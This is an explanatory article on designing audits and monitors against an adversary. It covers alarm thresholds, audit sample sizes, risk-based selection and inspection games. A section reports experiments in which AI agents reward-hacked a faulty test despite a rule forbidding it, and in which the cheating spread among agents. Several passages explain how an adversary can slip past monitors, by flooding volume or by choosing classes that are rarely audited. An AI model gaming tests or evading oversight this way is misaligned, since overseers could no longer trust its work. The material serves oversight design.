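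The weakness is that anyone who controls the volume of records also controls the threshold. If the volume rises tenfold, an item has to be ten times as unusual to raise an alarm. Bridges and colleagues point out that an adversary could flood the system during an attack to raise the threshold and avoid detection. Something similar happened by accident in their own test, where merging the attack data with ordinary traffic nearly doubled the volume during the attack. The adjusting threshold flagged 0.21% of the attack records, compared with 0.40% for a fixed threshold, though it still raised nearly 50 alarms when the attack began.

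They propose a separate detector for volume. It takes one reading per minute however many records arrive, so a flood of records can't change its threshold the way it changes the main one. This only limits the damage. If the volume alarm goes off at twice the normal rate, an adversary can still make the main threshold up to twice as strict without setting it off.

An unexpected number of alarms can also reveal a bad baseline. Bridges and colleagues examined a detector whose designers had left out the most unusual 15% of the data each time they fitted their model of normal traffic. At a setting that should have produced two alarms in 200 readings, it produced more than 60. Bridges and colleagues concluded that the model fit poorly, and they recommend relearning the baseline in such cases. The overseer should first rule out an attack, because a baseline relearned during an attack will include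 it as normal traffic.

### When a baseline does not carry over

Even an accurate error rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that show how quickly a rate can change. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade getting around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test.

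In the main series of experiments, which used one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could see a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

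An even smaller change raised the rate. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 did. Rejecting cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

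The rate also depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where Vaid had planted one cheat, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

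Errors that spread also undermine the count alarm, which assumes that items go wrong independently. In the large networks, Vaid found that only 2% of agents cheated if none of their neighbors did, compared with 44% if at least one neighbor had. In an extreme case, the department's 10,000 items come from 100 teams, and each team's 100 items all go wrong together or not at all. If each team has a 1% chance of this happening, the average is still 100 errors a month, but the standard deviation is 99.5 instead of 9.95. Even with no adversary, an alarm at 130 would then go off in about 26% of months.

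The overseer therefore needs to measure the rate again, with the workers in their usual teams, whenever the model, the instructions or the information that workers share changes. It also needs to check how much the monthly counts vary, since the average alone would not have revealed the problem in the last example.

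## Choosing how many items to audit

About 1% of the department's 10,000 monthly items go wrong by accident, and 20 chosen errors would cause the loss the company wants to prevent, so b is 20. The department audits 200 items a month. About 60 would be enough to check whether the general level of error is acceptable, but it would need to audit well over 1,000 to be fairly sure of finding at least one of 20 bad items.

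### Samples based on a tolerable rate

Auditors of US public companies follow *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). An auditor checking amounts of money starts with the tolerable misstatement, the largest total error an account can contain without making the company's financial statements materially wrong. The auditor then decides how much risk to accept of passing an account whose error exceeds that limit, and estimates how large and how frequent the errors are likely to be.

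Auditors also test controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. They set a tolerable rate, which is the highest share of items that could break the rule without making the auditors rely on it less. The standard gives 5% or less as reasonable for an auditor who plans to rely heavily on the control without testing it in other ways, and 10% or more for one who relies on it less or has other evidence. In its example, a sample of 60 items with no violations supports a tolerable rate of 5%, because if 5% of all items broke the rule, a random sample of 60 would contain no violations less than 5% of the time.

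This is the version in force in early December 2026. An amendment that takes effect on December 15 changes only a paragraph about risks that don't come from sampling, such as overlooking an error in a document. The amendment accompanies a new quality control standard, which the Securities and Exchange Commission cleared in November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

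Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked six large accounting firms how they apply such rules. For tests of controls, the firms usually planned on finding no violations and used tolerable rates of 5% to 10%. At 90% to 95% confidence, that gives samples of 22 to 59 items.

For the department's 10,000 items, a tolerable rate of 5% means 500 bad items. A sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those 500, but only an 11% chance of including one if there are 20. The firms use these samples to check whether a control works, and they combine them with other tests. But a clean sample of 59 is weak evidence that nobody has slipped in 20 bad invoices.

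The tolerable misstatement is closer to b, because it is an amount of harm. The total is hard to estimate, however. Auditors project the errors in a sample onto the whole account, so 3,000 dollars of error in 50 items out of 1,000 becomes 60,000 dollars. Suppose an adversary has made 20 errors of 10,000 dollars each in the department's 10,000 items. Most samples of 59 items contain none of these errors, so the projected loss is zero. If a sample contains one, the projected loss is about 1.7 million dollars, more than eight times the real loss of 200,000 dollars.

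Under AS 2315, an auditor who expects fewer or smaller errors can take a smaller sample. But if an adversary needs only a few errors to cause harm, the overseer needs a larger sample, because a few bad items are harder to find than many.

### The chance of finding one of b bad items

Suppose there are 10 items, 2 of them bad, and an auditor examines 3 at random without examining any twice. The first is good with probability 8/10. If it is, 7 of the remaining 9 items are good, so the second is good with probability 7/9, and the third with probability 6/8. The auditor therefore misses both bad items with probability 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%, and finds at least one with probability 53%. With n items, b of them bad, and u examined, the chance of missing them all is

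(n − b)/n × (n − b − 1)/(n − 1) × … ,

with one factor for each item examined.

A shortcut called the rule of three avoids this long product. For a 95% chance of finding a bad item, the auditor examines 3n/b items, enough to expect three bad ones among them. If the auditor put each item back before drawing the next, each draw would miss with probability 1 − b/n, and u draws would all miss with probability (1 − b/n)^u, which is about e^(−ub/n). This falls to 5% when ub/n is almost exactly 3. For a 99% chance, Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, suggests a "rule of five", or 5n/b items, although 4.6n/b would be enough.

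The rule of three gives a somewhat larger sample than necessary because it assumes auditors put each item back before drawing the next, which they don't. In the election with 400 precincts, 10 of them bad, it gives 120 precincts. Rivest calculates that 120 draws with replacement would reach only about 104 different precincts, close to the correct sample size of 103.

Aslam and colleagues get a more accurate formula by following the bad items instead of the draws. If the auditor examines u of n items, a given bad item escapes with probability 1 − u/n. If it does, the next bad item is one of the n − 1 others, of which the auditor examines u, so it escapes with probability 1 − u/(n − 1). This continues for all b bad items. The denominators run from n down to n − b + 1, and their average is n − (b − 1)/2. Using that average in every factor and solving for u gives

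u = (n − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b)),

rounded up, where c is the detection probability the overseer wants. For the 400 precincts this is 395.5 × 0.2589 = 102.4, so the auditor examines 103. Aslam and colleagues proved that the formula never gives too small a sample. In their tests with up to 10,000 items, it was never more than one too large.

For the department, with b = 20 and c = 95%, the formula gives 1,390 items, nearly seven times the 200 it audits now. Auditing 200 items gives a 33% chance of including at least one of the 20. A 50% chance requires 341 items, and a 99% chance requires 2,055.

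If the budget is fixed, the overseer can instead calculate how many errors there must be for the audit to reliably find at least one. With 200 audited items and a 95% chance of detection, that number is 148. An adversary who needs only 20 errors can stay far below it.

These calculations assume that the auditor draws items at random. Christensen and colleagues found that five of the six firms also allowed haphazard selection, where staff pick items without following a pattern or using random numbers. The formula guarantees nothing in that case, because staff may avoid certain kinds of item without noticing, and an adversary may know which.

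The size of an item also matters. Aslam and colleagues point to earlier work by Neff on how much an audit can save by using many small items that are easy to test. In the election, auditing 103 precincts means counting about 103,000 ballots. To erase the lead of 4,000 votes, the adversary has to change 2,000 of the 400,000 ballots. If the auditors can compare individual paper ballots with the machine's record of each, b is 2,000 and n is 400,000, and the formula gives a sample of 598 ballots.

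### Fixed-percentage audits

Many audits examine a fixed percentage of items, such as the 1% of precincts that California requires. At an audit rate r, each bad item escapes with probability 1 − r, so all b of them escape with probability of about (1 − r)^b. The detection probability therefore depends on b, which an official who simply picks a percentage hasn't considered. For the department's 10,000 items, the figures are:

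| Chosen errors (b) | Chance that a 1% audit includes one | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 5% | 4,507 |
| 20 | 18% | 1,390 |
| 100 | 64% | 294 |
| 300 | 95% | 98 |
| 500 | 99% | 59 |

Rivest points out that, by the rule of three, a 1% audit is large enough only if b is at least 300. An audit of that size is far too small for the department, but would be larger than necessary if b were 500.

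The first row is the hardest case. When one error is enough for the adversary, as with a security hole in a code change, the chance that the sample includes it equals the audit rate. Sampling therefore saves almost no work, and the overseer has to either examine nearly every item or make a single error less harmful.

A fixed sample size can be just as misleading. According to AS 2315, the number of items in an account has virtually no effect on the sample size unless the account is very small. That is true if the auditor is looking for a given percentage of errors, because a larger account then contains more of them. But if the department grows to 100,000 items a month and 20 errors still do the same harm, the overseer needs to examine about 13,900 items. A sample of 59 would have a 1% chance of including an error. It therefore makes sense to audit a constant percentage as the work grows,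 provided that someone calculated that percentage from b.

The overseer can also reduce the sample by raising b. At present a manager checks every invoice on which more than 10,000 dollars could be lost. If the limit were 5,000 dollars, an adversary would need 40 bad invoices instead of 20 to cause the same loss, and the sample would fall from 1,390 to 721. The change saves work if fewer than about 670 invoices a month fall between the two limits, assuming the manager's check takes as long as an audit.

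### The formula nuclear inspectors use

Nuclear inspectors calculate b from an amount of material. In its safeguards manual, the IAEA (1982) starts from a goal amount M, such as the significant quantity of 8 kilograms of plutonium. If each item contains x kilograms on average, an adversary has to empty at least M/x items to get that much. Like Aslam and colleagues, the manual assumes that the adversary falsifies no more items than necessary. If the group contains N items and the inspectors accept a probability β of missing the theft, they examine

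N × (1 − β^(x/M))

items, rounded up. Since M/x is b, this is almost the same as the election formula. One of the manual's examples is a stock of 360 containers of mixed oxide powder, each with 0.375 kilograms of plutonium. The adversary has to empty about 21 of them, and with β at 5% the inspectors examine 48. Another is a group of 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium each and a goal amount of 1,500 kilograms. There b is 75 and the sample is 470. The audit rate is 13% in one case and 4% in the other, although the detection probability is the same.

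The manual also gives a more exact version, which is algebraically identical to the formula that Aslam and colleagues later published for elections. It would reduce the 48 containers to 46. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that a calculation based on the exact probabilities never saves more than three items in any case relevant to safeguards. That saving matters only if each measurement is expensive.

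An adversary might also take a little from each of several groups of items, so that no single sample is likely to detect the theft. The formula allows for this. The manual describes a plant with seven groups, where each group's sample is large enough to detect the loss of the whole 1,500 kilograms from that group. If the adversary takes 400 kilograms from one group, 1,000 from another and 100 from a third, the three samples miss the theft with probabilities of 45%, 14% and 81%, but the chance that all three miss it is the product, 4.9%. Taking a share k of the goal amount from a group leaves a miss probability of about β^k, and the shares add up to 1, so the product is about β for any split.

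The manual then treats the problem as a game in which the adversary chooses the split that is hardest to detect and the inspectors choose the sample sizes that maximize the chance of detecting even that split. For the two largest groups, this gives samples of 479 and 477, compared with 470 and 475 from the simple formula.

### Examiners who miss errors

Aslam and colleagues assume that an examiner always recognizes a bad item. If the department's examiners recognize only 70% of the bad items they examine, the probability of catching a given bad item falls from u/n to 0.7 × u/n. The sample then has to grow from 1,390 to about 1,990 items to keep the detection probability at 95%.

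A larger sample can't always make up for weak examiners. If b is 1, one examiner who checks all 10,000 items still has only a 70% chance of detection. A second examiner raises the chance to 91% if the two make independent mistakes, and the overseer needs a third to get beyond 95%. If b is 20, adding a second examiner is a poor use of time. Each would have to check about 1,530 items, for a total of 3,060 examinations, while one examiner working alone needs only 1,990.

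The 70% figure has to apply to the errors an adversary would choose. Examiners may recognize most honest mistakes and still miss a well-forged invoice. If they never recognize some kind of error, no sample is large enough to catch it. AS 2315 acknowledges that auditors may fail to recognize a misstatement even if they examine every item, but says that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. An overseer facing an adversary should want evidence that the risk is negligible before assuming it is.

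Nuclear inspectors handle this problem with two kinds of test. A quick test, such as tipping a container to feel whether it is roughly the right weight, reveals a large theft but not a small one. Suppose it detects a loss only if more than 20% of a container's material is gone. The adversary can avoid detection by taking just under 20% from each container, but then needs 375 of the 12,000 containers to collect 1,500 kilograms, instead of 75. Because b is now larger, the inspectors need to measure only 96 containers accurately to have a 95% chance of including one that the adversary took from. They therefore test 470 containers quickly and 96 carefully. The department could likewise use a short check to find large losses and a longer check, on fewer invoices, to find small losses.

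An adversary can also prevent an auditor from examining an item. AS 2315 states that sampling recorded items won't reveal items left out of the records, so an auditor looking for unrecorded purchases might sample later payments instead. In tests of controls, auditors ordinarily count a selected item as a violation if they can't examine it. This rule is sensible against an adversary, who could otherwise hide a violation by withholding the documents.

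### Honest errors in the sample

In the formulas, detection means finding at least one bad item in the sample, and the IAEA's manual follows this rule strictly. The rule is practical when honest items almost never look bad. But in the department, a sample of 1,390 items will contain about 14 honest mistakes in a normal month, so an alarm triggered by any error would go off every month.

Counting the errors in the sample doesn't solve the problem either. If 20 of the 10,000 items contain chosen errors, the sample will include about three of them on average, which raises the expected count from 14 to 17. But the honest count already varies by three or four from month to month. Even checking all 10,000 items would find about 120 errors instead of 100, and honest months reach 120 about 3% of the time.

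Auditing the 1,390 items therefore gives the overseer a 95% chance of examining at least one error the adversary chose, but someone still has to distinguish it from the honest mistakes. The overseer should account for the work of investigating about 14 honest mistakes a month when deciding how many items to audit.

### Combining machine checks with human samples

Examining 1,390 items by hand every month takes a lot of work, so an overseer may have a machine score all 10,000 and have people examine those it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring inside the company, followed by a human response. OpenAI runs a parallel system on all the tool-using work its GPT-6 Astra model does for outside users.

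The human sample can be smaller if a machine has already checked everything. AS 2315 offers a simple model, as a planning aid, for this kind of reduction: the auditor multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails. Suppose the company's own controls would miss a serious misstatement half the time, and the auditor's comparisons of overall figures would miss 30% of those the controls missed. To keep the total risk at 5%, the auditor can then accept a 33% risk of missing the misstatement in the sample. For the department, that would reduce the sample from 1,390 items to about 530.

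The multiplication is reasonable for accidental errors. But an adversary who knows what the controls and comparisons overlook can stick to errors of that kind, leaving the sample as the only safeguard. The risk of missing those errors is then 33% rather than 5%.

The machine's average detection rate isn't enough to determine how many items people should audit. Suppose the machine catches half of all chosen errors in tests. If it catches each error independently with a probability of 50%, it will miss all 20 of a month's errors only about once in a million months, and the department hardly needs a human sample. But there may instead be a 50% chance that it recognizes the adversary's method and catches all 20, and a 50% chance that it catches none. The average is still ten errors, but the human sample now has to find an error at least 90% of the time to bring the total risk of missing every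 error down to 5%, which takes 1,087 items.

If the adversary might know how to get past the machine, the overseer should set the size of the human sample as if the machine caught nothing. If the machine flags 100 items and all 20 bad ones are among the other 9,900, people need to examine 1,376 of the unflagged items as well as the 100 flagged ones. The machine can still catch careless adversaries and honest mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the number of items people have to examine.

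## Choosing which items to audit

The sample sizes so far assume that the auditor is equally likely to pick any item. Many auditors instead spend more time where they expect more errors. This is a good way to find honest mistakes, but it also lets an adversary see which items get less attention.

### Risk-based selection

Under risk-based selection, the overseer audits a larger share of the items in classes with higher expected error rates. Suppose that 1,000 of the department's 10,000 invoices are in foreign currency and that 5.5% of these contain an honest mistake, compared with 0.5% of the 9,000 domestic invoices. There are then 55 mistakes among the foreign-currency invoices and 45 among the domestic ones. If the department divides its 200 audits in the same proportion, it audits 110 foreign-currency invoices and 90 domestic ones.

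These audits find six or seven honest mistakes a month, while 200 audits spread evenly would find two. But if an adversary puts 20 errors among the domestic invoices, these audits have an 18% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 33% for audits spread evenly. If the 20 errors were among the foreign-currency invoices, these audits would have about a 90% chance of including one, so an adversary who knows the plan will avoid those invoices.

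A count alarm does the opposite and makes the foreign-currency invoices attractive to the adversary. An overseer who uses both methods should check how well the combination protects each class.

### Whether auditors anticipate the adversary

Bowlin (2011), in *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk*, tested in a laboratory whether auditors allow for this. Participants played a simplified audit game, some as auditors and some as company managers. Some accounts had a high risk of accidental misstatement, while others looked safe. The auditors divided their resources among the accounts, and the managers could misstate an account on purpose. Bowlin asked some of the auditors to predict what the managers expected them to do and how the managers would respond. The amount of audit resources also varied.

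Auditors who were not asked these questions concentrated on the accounts with a high risk of accidental error, and the managers took advantage by overriding the safe-looking accounts more often. Auditors who had to answer the questions put more resources into the safe-looking accounts, whether they had many resources or few.

The doctoral thesis behind the article, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, adds that the questions made auditors use more resources in total, with almost all of the increase going to the safe-looking accounts. The auditors did not move effort away from the risky accounts. An overseer who has already spent the whole budget may therefore gain less from such a prompt.

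Other experiments suggest that differences in accidental risk distract auditors from people's motives. In *Contrast Effects and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, auditors largely ignored managers' incentives when accounts differed in accidental risk. When the accounts had similar accidental risk, auditors paid more attention to incentives but worked harder where managers faced large penalties. Game theory predicts less auditing there, because the penalties already discourage misreporting. Kachelmeier, Majors and Williamson (2014), in *Does Intent Modify Risk-Based Auditing?*, found that participants adjusted their effort less to the level of risk when the risk came from deliberate acts than when the same risk was accidental.

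Risk-based selection can also change how honest people behave. Regulators inspect auditors' work, mostly choosing the audits they consider riskiest. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which 182 experienced auditors planned the hours for an audit. They planned about seven more hours for trade receivables, the money customers owe, when an inspection of that account seemed likely, although the risk of misstatement was the same. They took hours away from accounts that were less likely to be inspected, even if those had a higher risk of misstatement.

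Bhaskar, in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, had participants audit two clients over 20 rounds. When inspections were possible, the riskier client was more likely to be inspected. Inspections raised effort only for that client. They also made participants more likely to approve the safer client's accounts despite a strong warning that something was wrong. Bhaskar attributes this to anxiety about inspections drawing attention away from the safer client. A supplementary study suggests that the problem arises mainly when auditors are very short of resources.

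### Weighting inspections by harm

An overseer who can't rely on intuition can calculate the inspection rates instead. Suppose that an undetected error of some type is worth R to the adversary, and that an error the overseer catches is worth nothing. If the overseer inspects items of that type with probability p, an error brings the adversary (1 − p)R on average. To keep this gain at or below some limit V, the overseer needs

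p = 1 − V/R,

or no inspection at all if R is below V. With V = 5, the rule gives these figures:

| Value of an undetected error (R) | Inspection probability | Adversary's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 5 | 0% | 5 |
| 2 | 0% | 2 |

The formula depends on how much an adversary could gain from an error, even one that honest people hardly ever make. It doesn't include the natural error rate.

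No other way of dividing the same inspection budget does better against an adversary who knows the inspection probabilities. If the overseer moves inspections from the items worth 10 to those worth 100, the adversary will choose the items worth 10 and gain more than 5. To push the gain below 5, the overseer must inspect a larger share of every type of item worth 5 or more, which takes a larger budget.

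*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) derives this rule from earlier work and shows how to find V. The overseer in the paper may inspect at most a fixed share of honest events. Since nearly all events are honest, this limit on false alarms also limits the total number of inspections. Raising V reduces the number of inspections, so a computer can find V by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, checking each time whether the midpoint keeps inspections within the budget.

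Suppose one error could gain an adversary up to 10,000 dollars on 500 of the department's invoices, 2,000 dollars on another 2,000 and 200 dollars on the remaining 7,500. The department can do 1,390 audits. If V is 5,000 dollars, the rule requires only 250 audits, so the department can lower V. At 1,250 dollars the rule requires about 1,190 audits, and at 625 dollars about 1,840, which is too many. The lowest V the department can achieve with 1,390 audits is about 1,057 dollars. The table also shows the result for the 200 audits the department does now.

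| Most that one error can gain | Invoices | Audit rate with 200 audits | Audit rate with 1,390 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 dollars | 500 | 40% | 89% |
| 2,000 dollars | 2,000 | 0% | 47% |
| 200 dollars | 7,500 | 0% | 0% |
| Highest average gain (V) | | 6,000 dollars | 1,057 dollars |

If the department spread 200 audits evenly over all the invoices, it would audit 2% of them, and an adversary could expect to gain $9,800 from a single error on one of the largest.

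Penalties reduce the inspection needed. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) studies an inspector who divides a budget among several sites, and allows for a penalty when the inspector catches a violation. If the adversary loses F when caught, the inspection probability that limits the average gain to V becomes (R − V)/(R + F). With R and F both at 100 and V at 5, that probability is 47.5%, compared with 95% without the penalty. This holds only if the adversary expects to be penalized when caught and cares about the penalty.

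When the budget is too small to prevent every violation, the best plan in that model again leaves the violator the same average gain at each of the most tempting sites and leaves the rest uninspected. Deutsch and colleagues also found that a larger budget can leave the inspector worse off. As the most tempting sites become less attractive, the violator starts to use another site as well, and the inspections may then prevent less damage. This can happen because the two sides value the sites differently. Petrova and colleagues assume that the overseer loses exactly what the adversary gains, so a larger budget never helps the adversary in their model.

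### When the value of an error is uncertain

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of R. Suppose V is 5 and the overseer thinks an error is worth 10, so it inspects half of the items. If the error is really worth 100, the adversary gains 50 on average, ten times the intended limit. If an error is really worth 40 but the overseer thinks it is worth 4, the overseer inspects nothing, so the adversary gains the full 40 and the overseer doesn't discover the mistake.

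Overestimating R for one type of item is safer for that type, but it uses inspections that other types need. The overseer should therefore look for firm upper limits, such as the $10,000 cap that the manager's check puts on any unchecked invoice.

The overseer can often estimate the harm from an error more easily than the adversary's gain. For example, a rival who wants to embarrass the company may gain a lot from an error that brings in no money. If the overseer uses its own loss as R, the rule limits the average harm from any one error to V, whatever the adversary wants. If the overseer knows the adversary's aims, it can save some effort by inspecting fewer of the items the adversary has no reason to target.

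The overseer may also be unable to see what the adversary did. In an example from Petrova and colleagues, an intruder uploads stolen data through a file-sharing service that an honest employee also uses, and the overseer sees only the total uploaded each hour. The same total could come from a busy employee alone or from a quiet employee and an intruder, so the overseer can't tell how much the intruder gained and can't apply the formula directly.

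They train a neural-network detector in rounds. In each round, they search for the adversary's best response to the current detector, then adjust the detector to catch it without raising too many false alarms. They tested this on 20,000 real queries to the internet's domain name system, which an intruder can misuse to send data out of a network. They aimed to flag no more than 5% of honest traffic. An adversary who knew the detector could expect a gain of 58.75, on a scale that roughly tracks the amount of data stolen. The gain was 85.83, or 46% more, against the best of four standard anomaly detectors, which flag whatever looks unusual, and 131 against the worst.

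Petrova and colleagues estimated these gains by trying 30,000 possible actions, so an adversary who searched more thoroughly might do better against any of the detectors. The overseer no longer has to observe the action, but the method still needs a formula for what each action is worth to the adversary.

### Items of unequal size

The harm-weighted rule limits what an adversary can gain from one error, but not from many. With 200 audits, the department leaves its 2,000-dollar invoices unaudited, so an adversary could make 100 errors there and cause the full loss of 200,000 dollars with no risk of the audit catching them.

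Elections pose the same problem, because an adversary can spread tampering over several precincts of different sizes. If auditors are equally likely to pick any precinct, the adversary can tamper with fewer precincts by choosing the largest ones. Rivest (2007), in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, proposes audit probabilities that remove this advantage.

Rivest wants the adversary to face the same risk from corrupting one precinct with 1,000 votes as from corrupting two with 500 each. The chance of escaping an audit in the large precinct must then equal the chance of escaping in both small ones, which is the product of the two separate chances. An exponential function has this property. A precinct with v votes gets an audit with probability

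1 − e^(−v/w),

where a smaller w means more auditing. If the corrupted precincts contain C votes in total, they all escape with probability e^(−C/w), however the adversary divides C among them. Setting w to C/3 therefore gives a 95% chance of auditing at least one corrupted precinct.

Rivest assumes that the adversary knows each precinct's audit probability but not the outcome of the random draw. The adversary does best by choosing the set of precincts most likely to escape audit among those with at least C votes in total. Finding that set is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most value into a limited space. Knapsack problems can be very hard, but Rivest's program solves this one in a fraction of a second even for large elections. Under the exponential rule, all sets with exactly C votes are equally risky, so the adversary only has to keep the total as close to C as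 possible without going below it.

Rivest tried the exponential rule on 640 precincts from a 2004 congressional race in Ohio, which ranged from 132 to 1,637 votes. He assumed a margin of 1% and an adversary who would change at most 20% of the votes in a precinct. With an average of 19 audited precincts, the rule had at least a 38% chance of detecting enough fraud to change the result, while picking 19 precincts with equal probability had an 18% chance. The exponential rule favors large precincts, which take longer to count, but that explains little of the difference. When Rivest gave the equal-probability method the same number of votes to count, its chance rose only to 20%.

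Even a 38% chance of detection is poor. Reaching 95% would require auditing up to about 120 of the 640 precincts, according to Rivest's formula, so choosing precincts better doesn't make up for too small a sample.

The exponential rule can do worse than the best possible plan when one precinct is large compared with C. Suppose three precincts have 3, 4 and 5 votes, the adversary needs to corrupt precincts with at least 8 votes in total, and the auditors can examine two precincts. The adversary can't reach 8 without the largest precinct, so always auditing it guarantees detection. The exponential rule gives only an 89% chance of detection.

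For precincts that are small compared with w, the exponential rule is nearly the same as selection in proportion to size. If v is a tenth of w, the exponential rule gives a probability of 9.5% and the proportional rule gives 10%. Aslam, Popa and Rivest compared both rules with methods based on equal-probability sampling in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, using data from Ohio and Minnesota. They found that accounting for size could cut the number of votes auditors had to count by a factor of two or three.

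In these methods, "size" can mean the largest possible error rather than the number of votes. This distinction also matters in financial audits, where auditors can select invoices in proportion to their amounts by drawing individual dollars at random and examining the invoices those dollars belong to. That works well for inflated invoices, but it would rarely select an invoice that someone has reduced from $10,000 to $100. To catch such errors, the overseer needs a limit on the possible error that doesn't depend on the recorded amount, such as the value of the goods delivered.

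The department can use Rivest's formula by replacing votes with the most that one error could cost. To have a 95% chance of auditing at least one of the errors behind a loss of 200,000 dollars, the department sets w at about 66,700 dollars. It then audits each 10,000-dollar invoice with a probability of 13.9%, each 2,000-dollar invoice with a probability of 3.0% and each 200-dollar invoice with a probability of 0.3%. That comes to about 151 audits a month on average, fewer than the 200 it does now.

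The earlier figure of 1,390 was much higher because it was calculated as if each of the 10,000 invoices could hide a loss of 10,000 dollars. An adversary gains nothing by splitting a 10,000-dollar error into five errors of 2,000 dollars, because the chance of escaping all the audits stays the same. These figures assume that the examiners recognize a chosen error when they see one.

The 151 audits would miss a single large error 86% of the time. If one error is enough to cause the harm, the overseer should use the harm-weighted rule and a larger budget. If the harm takes many errors, the exponential rule is more efficient.

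### Deciding which alerts to investigate

Overseers also have to choose among alerts when a monitor raises more than they can investigate. In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) studied this problem at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff opened electronic patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. An alert might mean that an employee had looked up a neighbor, a colleague or someone with the same last name.

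If an auditor always investigates the most serious type of alert first, those alerts can use up the whole budget. An employee who knows this can choose a violation that raises a less serious alert, which nobody will then investigate. In Yan and colleagues' method, the auditor picks the order of alert types at random, using calculated probabilities, and limits how much of the budget each type can use. The calculation assumes that employees know the probabilities and respond in the way that benefits them most.

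Yan and colleagues tested the method on 28 workdays of hospital records from 2017, with seven types of alert, and on a public dataset of 1,000 credit applications, with five. They compared it with three simpler policies:

- a random order of alert types, with the spending limits their method had calculated
- random spending limits, with the best order for those limits
- a fixed order that starts with the violations worth most to the adversary and investigates as many alerts of each type as possible before moving on

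Their method did better than all three on both datasets. The fixed order tended to do very poorly because adversaries could predict it, and random limits generally came closest to the full method. In the hospital data, a budget of 90 investigations a day, about a fifth of the average number of alerts in the test, was enough to deter every simulated adversary.

That result depends on gains and penalties that the researchers made up, and it assumes that adversaries are fully rational and attack at most once. Yan and colleagues say it is unclear how much the advantage would change with other values. Two years later, Petrova and colleagues used no predefined alert types, so their detector can work directly with measurements such as the amount of data sent. However, their model has only one adversary, while Yan and colleagues allowed for many.

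### Keeping every class open to audit

Every class of item should have some chance of a random audit, including the classes that look safe. Otherwise an adversary can find a class that nobody checks and make as many errors there as they like.

This approach spends time on items that are nearly always fine. The department's 90 audits of domestic invoices find an honest mistake only about once every two months, while the same effort on foreign-currency invoices would find about five a month. If honest mistakes do most of the harm, missing those extra mistakes is a real loss.

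But the number of mistakes found is a poor measure of what these audits achieve, because the audits also limit how much an adversary can do undetected. Without them, the overseer can't know whether the class is still safe. If the department stops auditing domestic invoices, it will find no errors there, however many an adversary makes, and may conclude from this that it was right to stop.

Covering small items can also take few audits. Under the exponential rule, only about 22 of the 151 audits go to the 7,500 smallest invoices. An adversary would need 1,000 errors among those invoices to cause a loss of 200,000 dollars, and the 22 audits would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A class in which fewer errors could do the same harm needs a higher audit rate, even if it has an excellent record.

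The overseer can still use risk-based selection to find honest mistakes, as long as it first sets aside enough audits for the random sample. Bhaskar notes that the PCAOB, an audit regulator that chooses most of its inspections by risk, has begun to choose some at random. Bhaskar warns that random selection could make auditors more anxious, and their decisions worse, if they feel they can't manage the risk of inspection.

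The overseer can publish the audit probabilities. University of Alabama research suggests managers are less likely to commit fraud if they know auditors think strategically. But the overseer should draw the sample only after the items are final, because an adversary who learns which items the auditors will examine can put errors in the others.

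## Setting the alarm threshold when the adversary responds to it

An adversary who knows how an overseer audits, and when the monitor raises an alarm, will take both into account before making any errors. The overseer can therefore look for the threshold that makes honesty the adversary's best response, instead of asking how many chosen errors a threshold would catch. That threshold depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, so finding it is a problem in game theory. The simplest case is a ticket check on public transport.

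### Checking tickets

In 1997 the treasurer of Munich complained that the fines collected by the city's ticket inspectors covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses the complaint to show that profit is a poor guide to how many inspectors a transport company needs. A single inspector would easily collect more in fines than they cost, because many passengers would travel without a ticket. If inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would pay and there would be no fines.

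Suppose that a ticket costs 3 euros, the fine is 60 euros and each check costs the company 1.50 euros. Avenhaus assumes that passengers choose whatever is cheaper on average, regardless of morals. A passenger without a ticket pays 60 euros if checked and nothing otherwise. If inspectors check 5% of passengers, traveling without a ticket costs 3 euros on average, the same as buying one. If they check 4%, it costs 2.40 euros, so under Avenhaus's assumption no passenger will buy a ticket.

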